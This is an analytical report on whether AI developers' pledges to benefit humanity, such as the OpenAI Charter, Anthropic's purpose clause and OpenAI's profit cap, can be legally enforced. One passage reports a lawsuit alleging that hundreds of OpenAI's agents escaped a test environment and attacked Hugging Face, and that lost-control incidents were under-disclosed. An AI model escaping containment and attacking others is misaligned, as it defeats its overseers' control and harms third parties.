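# AI developers' pledges to benefit all of humanity, and whether they can be enforced

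## What have AI developers promised humanity, and what makes a promise binding?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five of the best known, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have each said publicly that their work should benefit humanity, society or everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and, for a time, xAI also wrote that aim into their legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls its business. Since October 2025, that business has been a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' returns. Anthropic is also a PBC.

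The sums involved have become very large. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, its Foundation's stake in the business was worth about $130 billion, according to the chair of OpenAI's board (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and made Anthropic one of the few listed companies worth more than $1 trillion (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

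Most people neither buy from AI developers nor own shares in them, and many could not afford their products. Whether these people can hold a developer to its promise depends on exactly what it promised and on the promise's legal form.

### What the companies have said

The best-known pledge is the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, which describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state, give the same purpose, as campaigners against OpenAI's restructuring pointed out in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The wording in OpenAI's tax filings has changed over time. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society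 or shareholders* compares the form for 2022, which describes AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with the one filed in late 2025, which matches the Charter. The newer version adds the word "all" and drops "safely" and the clause about financial return. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the mission at greater length in a blog post, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out five principles to guide the work.

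Anthropic put its pledge in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware company and sets its basic rules. The software developer Willison (2026) looked through copies obtained from the state and found that the 2021 certificate committed Anthropic to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 used the phrase "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Much the same wording appears in the prospectus for investors, on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

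Google DeepMind makes its pledges on undated web pages. On one, which is mostly a history of the laboratory, it describes itself as working to ensure that AI benefits everyone. A similar mission statement appears on *Finding humour in AI*, its page for a video about using AI creatively.

Meta's promise came from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a July 2025 letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants each person to have their own superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In an essay of 10 August 2026, "The Future is for Everyone", he again argued for making the technology available to everyone rather than a select few, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

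Elon Musk's company xAI made a formal pledge in 2023, when it incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation. That status obliged it to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. In May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, xAI gave up the status without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC's reporting. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket maker SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes a line about AI from SpaceX's filing, and that line concerns spreading life to other planets and understanding the universe.

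| Company | Whom or what its AI should benefit | Kind of document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "all of humanity" | OpenAI's Charter | 2018 |
| OpenAI | "all of humanity"; AI for "as many people as possible" | Blog post by Altman | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | "humanity", over the long term | Certificate of incorporation, as Anthropic quotes it in its prospectus | Prospectus of November 2026; the first certificate, of 2021, had other wording |
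| Google DeepMind | "everyone" | Web page of Google DeepMind | Undated |
| Meta | "everyone" | Letter by Zuckerberg on Meta's website | July 2025 |
| xAI | "society and the environment, taken as a whole" | Nevada incorporation, as The Decoder reported it | 2023, repealed May 2024 |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | No people named in the line on AI | Prospectus, as TechRepublic quotes it | 2026 |

### Three things "benefit" can mean

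A developer that promises to benefit humanity can be promising not to harm people, for instance by not releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes human control. It can also be promising to let people use the technology, or to share some of what it earns.

A farmer in Malawi with no smartphone or bank account benefits if developers keep their models safe, even if she never hears of them. A cheap chatbot doesn't help her until she has a phone, a signal and a model that handles her language well. A share of the profits might reach her as cash or a clinic. It might equally fund a laboratory in California and reach her decades later as a drug, if at all.

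These aims can also conflict. A developer protects people by holding back a dangerous model but denies them its use, and charging high prices gives it more money to share but fewer users. Altman imagines periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some "empowerment", his word for letting people do what they want with AI, for more resilience against AI's risks.

Most of the pledges do not say which of these things the company is offering. The Charter is most specific about harm, committing OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It does not set a price, a minimum level of access or a share of revenue. Altman's principles touch on all three meanings: minimising harm, putting AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and "universal prosperity", though he looks partly to governments for the last of these and thinks they may need new economic models.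 Taylor gives a figure for the promise, an initial $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation is to spend on health and on protecting society against AI's risks. A great deal of that money could be spent in those fields before any of it reaches a particular group of people.

The word "responsible" in Anthropic's stated purpose suggests avoiding harm, but the purpose is otherwise open to interpretation. On the website for its share sale, Anthropic quotes its founders on faster science, higher economic growth and cures for major diseases "within reach", but they do not say for whom. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the company has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of what they own. The purpose clause in Anthropic's certificate mentions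 none of these financial promises. Google DeepMind's phrase "benefits everyone" does not indicate what the benefits would be.

Meta is the exception, because Zuckerberg plainly means access. He contrasts his vision with that of others in the industry who, as he tells it, would automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a "dole" of the output. That comes close to rejecting the idea that benefit means a share of the money. In his vision, people would get access through Meta's own products, which advertising pays for. Advertising brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, most of it through Facebook and Instagram, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. A service funded by advertisers can be free to users, so poverty alone need not shut people out. But nothing in the 2025 letter obliges Meta to keep the service free, or to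 offer it where advertisers have little to gain.

"Humanity" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the species as a whole or each person in it. A cure that only rich countries can afford benefits humanity as a whole but doesn't benefit everyone. xAI's old wording, "taken as a whole", suggested the first meaning, and a company could satisfy it while leaving many people with nothing. OpenAI's "all of humanity" suggests the second, which makes it the more demanding promise, if it is a promise in the legal sense.

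### Where a company can put a promise

The same pledge can have quite different legal effects in different places. Shareholders own an ordinary for-profit corporation, and a board of directors oversees it. Directors owe fiduciary duties, legal duties of loyalty and care toward those whose affairs they manage. In its 2023 post introducing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic explained that only shareholders can therefore elect, remove or sue directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with the company over terms, but the general public has no dealings with it and so cannot charge it for harm or pay it for benefits.

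Musk's offer to buy Twitter was far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that refusing it would therefore have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum.

A PBC is meant to loosen that constraint. Its directors have a duty to balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the PBC as a company that has to advance its mission and consider all stakeholders. In its 2023 post, Anthropic wrote of "latitude" and added that the law permits directors to balance the public's interest but does not make them directly accountable to the public. The two accounts are compatible, because a director can owe a duty that hardly anyone has the power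 to enforce.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn money and pay salaries, but it may not distribute its surplus to insiders, and if it is a charity, the law requires it to use its property for charitable purposes. Because it has no owners to object to misuse, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. This is why Not For Private Gain, a letter about OpenAI, is addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It describes the public as the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

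In a trust, a trustee holds property or powers for someone else's benefit. If a grandmother leaves a house in trust for her grandson, he can sue the trustee for letting it rot. A less common kind, the purpose trust, serves an aim instead of a person. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, is a purpose trust, so no member of the public has the grandson's right, as a beneficiary, to sue its trustees.

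A contract, finally, is a promise that courts enforce because each side gave or promised something in return. The parties can sue on it, but an outsider generally can only if the parties meant to give that outsider a right. An agreement with a public authority can have some of the same force. In 2025 OpenAI gave written commitments to the two attorneys general. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), these require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. This duty is much firmer than anything on a web page, but it concerns harm and doesn't give anyone access or money.

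### Four questions to put to any pledge

1. Does the company have a legal duty, or has it only stated an aim?
2. Does the duty require the company to do anything for non-customers?
3. Who has standing to enforce the duty, and what remedy could a court give them?
4. Who can amend the duty or waive it?

The first question is whether a pledge creates a duty, because an aim does not become an obligation by appearing in a formal document. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the 2004 prospectus for its stock market listing, a document closely regulated under securities law, but the motto was still not legally binding, as ABC News notes.

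A board with a real duty to consider the interests of the farmer in Malawi can fulfill that duty and still decide against her. A duty to pursue "benefit" is even looser if the company chooses how to measure benefit, and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to do that.

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. Judges decide whether a person has standing before they consider the merits, so a court will dismiss a claim from someone without it even if the company has plainly broken its word. In US federal courts, claimants must show that the defendant caused them a concrete, personal injury that a ruling could repair. Someone who complains that humanity has not benefited will struggle to meet that standard, because they share the injury with eight billion others. State law also reserves most claims about the conduct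 of directors or trustees for particular people, such as shareholders or the attorney general.

The remedy matters as much as the right to sue. A court might award money, forbid a transaction or order directors to reconsider a decision. When shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf and win damages, the money normally goes to the company, so people who are not its customers could gain nothing.

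AI developers can change their pledges, and some already have. xAI dropped its benefit status within about a year, and Anthropic reworded its purpose after 2021. Altman says OpenAI's operating principles will change, and promises only to be open about when, how and why. Stronger arrangements can also be undone. According to NPR, Anthropic's seven co-founders can dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust if they all agree and a majority of shareholder votes backs them.

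### A pledge in a newspaper

Suppose the chief executive of a software company tells a newspaper that the company will donate a tenth of its profits. The next year it makes $500 million and gives away nothing.

It probably had no legal duty to give. Nobody gave anything in exchange for the promise, so there is no contract. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when a particular person relied on it and ended up worse off. If the chief executive had told a hospital to expect $5 million and the hospital had hired nurses because of that, the hospital could argue that the promise should be enforced. Some courts have also enforced written pledges to named charities without requiring proof of reliance. The newspaper's readers did not rely on the promise in this way, and they are not charities named in a written pledge.

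Even if the pledge to donate a tenth of profits were binding, it would do little for people who aren't customers. It doesn't specify a recipient, so a gift to the chief executive's old university would satisfy it. A company that spends all it earns on growth may also report no profit for years, and would then owe nothing.

Few people, if any, have standing to demand the $50 million. The newspaper, its readers and the charities that had hoped to receive the money have no claim to it. The attorney general supervises charitable assets, but this money never became one. An investor who bought shares because of the interview might sue over a misleading statement, and a consumer-protection agency might act if the company had used the pledge to sell software. Those cases would depend on whether the statement deceived people. The likely remedies are damages for investors, refunds, a fine or an order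 to stop making the claim, none of which would send the money to a charity.

The company can also drop the pledge whenever it likes. It needs no vote and no one's consent.

The same promise of a tenth would bind the company differently in other legal forms. If the company signs a contract with a hospital network in return for the use of the network's name, the network can sue for its $50 million, but the two can also agree to cancel the deal, and patients will usually have no say. If the company writes the tenth into its certificate of incorporation, directors who ignore it breach a duty, but the people best placed to sue them are the shareholders, who gain from the breach and can join with the board to vote the clause out. If the company gives a tenth of its shares outright to an independent charity that builds clinics in poor countries, it cannot take them back, and the charity profits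 when the company does. The farmer still could not sue the charity for a clinic, but an attorney general could stop it from spending the money on something else.

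## Does the OpenAI Charter bind OpenAI?

American lawyers often call a certificate of incorporation a "charter", but the OpenAI Charter is only a web page of a few hundred words. No law required OpenAI to write it, and nobody else signed it. It is similar to the chief executive's promise in a newspaper, although parts of it are much more specific, and OpenAI has since mentioned it in an agreement with California.

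### What each clause would require

In the Charter's section "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI "for the benefit of all". Taken literally, this promise rules out a launch that enriches subscribers but leaves a farmer in Malawi worse off. But it applies only to AGI, and the Charter names nobody to decide when AGI has arrived. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling harmful uses of AI, including today's systems, which would require it to turn away some paying customers.

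OpenAI states in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." To honour that duty, it would have to refuse a profitable deal whenever humanity would be better off without it. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for eight billion people who want different things. A cheap translation model helps a shopkeeper in Lagos and may put a translator in Lima out of work, and a fiduciary to both has no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI also promises only to "minimize" conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, whereas a trustee must normally avoid conflicts or get permission for them.

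OpenAI does not become humanity's fiduciary by calling itself one. Courts look for a relationship that the law recognises, such as that between a director and a corporation, and humanity never entrusted its affairs to OpenAI. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit do owe similar duties to its "public beneficiaries" under Delaware law, as OpenAI acknowledged in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), but those duties come from nonprofit law, not from the Charter.

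The Charter's most unusual promise is in its "Long-term safety" section. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. Taken literally, the promise would require OpenAI to halt its own competing work and help a rival such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, at enormous cost to its investors.

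The promise leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI judges whether the rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". The promise also applies only if someone else is ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. A company that believes this can conclude that no rival is about to build AGI first. An agreement between competitors that one will stop competing could also raise antitrust problems.

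Under the Charter's heading "Technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. A board could cite that heading to justify continuing to race, or cite "Long-term safety" to justify stopping.

Finally, under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 this meant publishing most of its research, though OpenAI warned that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. To comply literally, OpenAI would have to share some research on safety, policy and standards, but the Charter doesn't specify how much. This is one of the few promises that offer something to non-customers before AGI exists, though most of them would have little direct use for a technical paper.

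### The purpose clause in the certificate

The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation has much more legal force than the Charter, because it limits what the corporation may do. Not For Private Gain argued in its open letter to the attorneys general that giving up nonprofit control would contradict the certificate and so be *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's legal powers).

The original 2015 certificate, which is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, gave the corporation's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It stated that the technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation would seek to open-source it "when applicable". It did not mention AGI or humanity. OpenAI later amended the purpose clause to match the mission in the Charter.

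The mission is therefore the part of the Charter with the firmest legal footing. The Charter may also help a court interpret the mission, since it defines AGI and OpenAI (2025) cited that definition in a letter to California's attorney general. Under the bylaws filed in 2017, only the nonprofit's directors, who were its sole members, could vote on changes to its certificate. But the original certificate dedicated the nonprofit's property "irrevocably" to its purposes, and a state attorney general can object if the directors use that property for anything else. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This gives the phrase a legal effect, but only through a public official.

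The memorandum with California gives the Charter a little weight. OpenAI agreed that its PBC "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions". On its face the duty is only to publish, though California could still argue that a company breaks the agreement if it publishes principles and doesn't use them. Even the *Statement* accepts that the promise to stop and assist could legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate, which it isn't.

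### How the mission changed

As a tax-exempt nonprofit, OpenAI describes its mission in an annual return to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use this description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. He compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found six wordings of the mission.

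| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI |
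| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

Most of the criticism has been about safety. The word "safely" was in the mission for only two years, but every return before the one for 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that omitting safety from the mission will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes both Ebrahim and OpenAI, which says the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". The PBC's certificate weakens Ebrahim's argument because it now requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions.

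For non-customers, I think the more important loss is the phrase about spreading benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, which was in every return before the one for 2024. It was the only part of the mission about who gets how much. If AGI brought investors a trillion dollars and the farmer in Malawi one dollar, it would arguably have benefited all of humanity, but not evenly.

In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that its "one mission" since its founding in December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The mission has not always been worded that way, but the claim is more reasonable as a description of the general aim, since every version names humanity or the public as the beneficiary.

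OpenAI's newer statements of principle leave out the Charter's strongest promises. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work is guided by the same five principles Altman had published in April. Altman mentions neither a fiduciary duty to humanity nor a promise to stop competing. The closest he comes is to say he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before it goes further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that "competition drives progress", whereas in the Charter it worried about a race. But OpenAI still worries about the risks, and in the same post it argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

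### Could anyone enforce the Charter as a contract?

A contract needs an offer that someone can accept, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and something given in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The offer can be open to the whole world. In 1892 an English court ordered the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to pay Louisa Carlill £100, because it had advertised that sum to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. American courts enforce public reward offers on the same principle.

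The claim fails because OpenAI asked humanity for nothing in return and no judge could work out from the Charter what any one person is owed, not because "all of humanity" is too large a group. Carlill, by contrast, had used the smoke ball as the advertisement required, and the advertisement specified a sum. The promise to stop and assist is more definite, but it depends on later agreements, and courts are generally unwilling to enforce an agreement to agree.

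The public could instead try to show that a contract between other parties was meant to give it rights. The Charter has appeared in at least one contract with investors. Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) warned them that the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. That warning protected OpenAI against investors who wanted more money, and is much harder to read as a promise to the public that OpenAI would always put the mission first.

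The memorandum looks more promising because California's attorney general signed it on behalf of the people of the state, but California's courts have been strict about claims by people who are not parties to a contract. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), unemployed residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that they said had taken federal money to train and hire them and had not done so. The California Supreme Court ruled that the residents could not sue, even though the contracts were supposed to help them. The rest of humanity has a weaker case under the memorandum, whose only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general.

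The hospital that hired nurses because of a promised gift would rely on a rule called promissory estoppel, which also requires the promise to be clear. A researcher who took a pay cut to join OpenAI because of its promise to stop competing and start assisting might have an argument, as might a rival that shared its plans in the expectation of help. Both would have to explain why they relied on a promise that left the key judgements to OpenAI. If they won, a court would normally compensate them for their own losses and would not order OpenAI to benefit anyone else. Most people have never read the Charter, so they could not claim to have relied on it. Musk, who did give OpenAI money in its early years, lost his lawsuit before a jury, and the court affirmed the verdict, according to OpenAI.

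### Misleading the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if no one could enforce the claim as a promise. "Benefits all of humanity" does not easily fit this definition. It is too vague for any customer to check, and few people choose a chatbot because of it.

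Specific statements about safety are a different matter. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays Curi's reporting, says the demands covered marketing materials as well as security incidents.

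California went further and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI has said that it is tightening isolation and monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect customer data.

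This claim is far stronger than one based on the mission because a court can check whether OpenAI monitored its tests. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, pay penalties of $2,500 per violation, make restitution and give up any profits from the practices. Safer testing would protect people who have never used ChatGPT, but they are unlikely to receive any of the money.

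The same California law once let people sue without claiming any injury of their own. In 2002, for example, the state's Supreme Court allowed the activist Marc Kasky to sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Two years later, California's voters restricted private lawsuits under the law to people who had lost money or property, so anyone else now has to rely on a public authority to act.

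### Misleading investors

Investors can sue a company over misleading statements even if it is not listed on a stock market, but US courts make an exception for "puffery", optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Hewlett-Packard shareholders claimed that the company's code of ethics had misled them because its chief executive was violating it at the time. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because it regarded the code as aspirational, and OpenAI's mission is at least as vague.

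The promise to stop and assist might not count as puffery, because an investor would care a lot about whether OpenAI might stop competing. If its leaders had secretly decided never to honour the promise, leaving it on the website could be misleading. But investors would struggle to show a loss, since their shares are probably worth more if OpenAI never stops. Securities law is more useful to the public when a broken promise also hurts the share price, as a hidden safety failure might, although the compensation still goes to investors.

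### How voluntary promises end

A legislature can make companies follow their own published policies, but penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its May 2026 safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, according to Not For Private Gain. The campaigners call that policy a "watered-down" version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI committed in the older document to working with outsiders to evaluate its models, whereas under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input".

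Without a law of this kind, a company can drop its pledge. Google's founders explained "Don't be evil" in the 2004 prospectus by arguing that shareholders would do better in the long run if the company did good things for the world, even at some short-term cost. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, later said that the motto gave employees a way to object to a bad idea. That is useful, but only if managers are willing to listen. In 2018 Google removed the phrase from the preface to its code of conduct, leaving it only in the closing line.

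Anthropic's promise was much more precise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pausing the training or release of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can do less useful safety research. The case against dropping them is that competition was predictable in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses when rivals keep going. Anthropic may well be right that stopping alone would do more harm than good, but the people the pause was meant to protect had no say in the decision.

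OpenAI's promise to stop and assist is vulnerable to the same pressure. Without withdrawing the promise, OpenAI could decide that no rival was both close enough and careful enough. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, and Not For Private Gain noted that the company had given little public indication of how it viewed the commitment. The campaigners asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on the mission whether it was still committed and what it had done to prepare.

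## What did OpenAI's profit cap promise the public, and what replaced it?

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's profit cap limited what each investor could earn from the company and sent anything above that limit to the nonprofit, which had to use it for its charitable purpose. This came close to giving the public a share of OpenAI's earnings, which the Charter does not do. In October 2025, OpenAI abolished the caps and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead.

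### How the cap worked

OpenAI decided it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March 2019, it announced a new business, OpenAI LP, which took over most of its employees (OpenAI, 2019). In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profits. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

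Each limited partner negotiated a cap on its returns in advance. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above a partner's cap belonged to the nonprofit.

Under the cap, an investor who put $10 million into the first round could keep up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated when OpenAI announced the plan. If the investor's share would have been worth $4 billion without a cap, the other $3 billion would go to the nonprofit. If the share was worth $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

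OpenAI wrote that, if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. If it generated 100 times what it owed them, the nonprofit would own 99% of the value. OpenAI said it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and it called the cap "an important first step".

The cap determined who would own the money but not who would eventually receive it, and OpenAI's announcement reserved nothing for people who couldn't afford its products. The cap also could provide money only if there were profits to divide. OpenAI was still spending more than it earned, and the nonprofit began 2025 with only about $14 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

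### How firm the cap was

The cap often attributed to OpenAI's old structure, which limited returns to 100 times the investment, applied only to the first round. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, later investors negotiated their own multiples. Microsoft, for example, was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019). In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments.

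A lower multiple is not necessarily a stricter limit, because later investors pay a higher price. If someone invests when a company is worth $3 billion, a 100-times cap takes effect at a value of $300 billion. If someone else invests at $100 billion with a nine-times cap, it takes effect only at $900 billion. (Both figures assume that the company issues no new shares in between.)

The caps were terms in OpenAI's agreements with its investors, so the parties could change them. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". Few investors would object to a higher cap, so only the nonprofit had a reason to refuse one. The nonprofit's main protection was a rule that only directors without a financial stake in the partnership could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI applied this rule to decisions about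 payouts, and the rule presumably also covered raising a cap.

According to the same forum post, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and grows sixfold in ten. The $1 billion limit on the $10 million investment would reach about $4.3 billion after eight years. An investor who waited that long for the $4 billion could keep all of it, and the nonprofit would not receive its $3 billion. Over the long run, such a cap limits profits only if they grow faster than 20% a year.

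Even so, Fortune (2024) reported in August 2024 that returns above the caps were still due to go to the nonprofit.

### Was the claim to the excess a charitable asset?

The nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was almost certainly a charitable asset. A right to future money is property even if the money never arrives, just as a charity that inherits a lottery ticket owns an asset before the draw.

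The nonprofit had to use its property for charitable purposes, so it could give up the claim to investors only in exchange for fair value. Conversions of nonprofit hospitals and insurers follow the same principle. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1996, about $3 billion went to two new health foundations.

The principle also applies to the reported 20% increases. Raising an investor's cap moves part of the nonprofit's claim to that investor. This can be a fair trade if it brings in money that the business couldn't otherwise raise. But OpenAI has not said what the nonprofit received in return, or confirmed that the increases happened.

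### What the nonprofit got instead

When OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, it did not mention the profit caps. In May 2025 it made clear that it would remove them, according to Not For Private Gain. Early press reports put the nonprofit's future stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

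The final deal, which closed on 28 October 2025, was considerably better. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the cap and received 26% of the ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All of them now own the same type of stock, with no cap on its returns.

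The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more equity the Foundation gets.

The exchange valued the company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion. If the company issued new shares in the meantime, it would have to be worth even more, because the warrant depends on the share price.

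OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. If it works like an ordinary warrant, its value at expiry is:

N × max(0, P − K)

Here N is the number of shares covered, P is the share price after 15 years and K is the set price. If the company pays this amount in shares, the Foundation receives N × (1 − K/P) of them. It would get almost no shares if P were just above K, and half of N if P were twice K. This fits OpenAI's description, but without N nobody outside the company can calculate the warrant's dollar value. For the same reason, investors can't calculate how much it might dilute their holdings, as PitchBook (2026) noted.

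The OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing shows that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares at the end of 2025, according to a report that Slashdot quotes. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same filing, describes these rights as warrants. If that is correct, the warrants were worth about 5% of the company on paper, but they may still expire worthless.

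Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. This concern is reasonable because the Foundation's safety committee can delay a model's release. But if only the price at the end of the 15 years matters, as OpenAI's description suggests, a delay of a few months in 2027 would cost the Foundation little. The warrant is more likely to encourage large gambles, because it pays nothing if the price rises only ninefold. The old claim to the excess had the same flaw, since it paid nothing unless OpenAI was hugely successful.

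### Comparing the cap with the shares

Let V be the value of the company and C the most that all the investors and employees together could take under their caps. In a simple model, the nonprofit's claim under the old structure was worth:

max(0, V − C)

It received nothing until everyone else had reached their caps, and every dollar after that. Its shares are worth 0.26V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which gives:

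V = C / 0.74

OpenAI never disclosed its caps, so any value for C is an assumption. If C was $1 trillion, the break-even point is a company value of about $1.35 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI (V) | Nonprofit's claim under the caps | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $0 | $222 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
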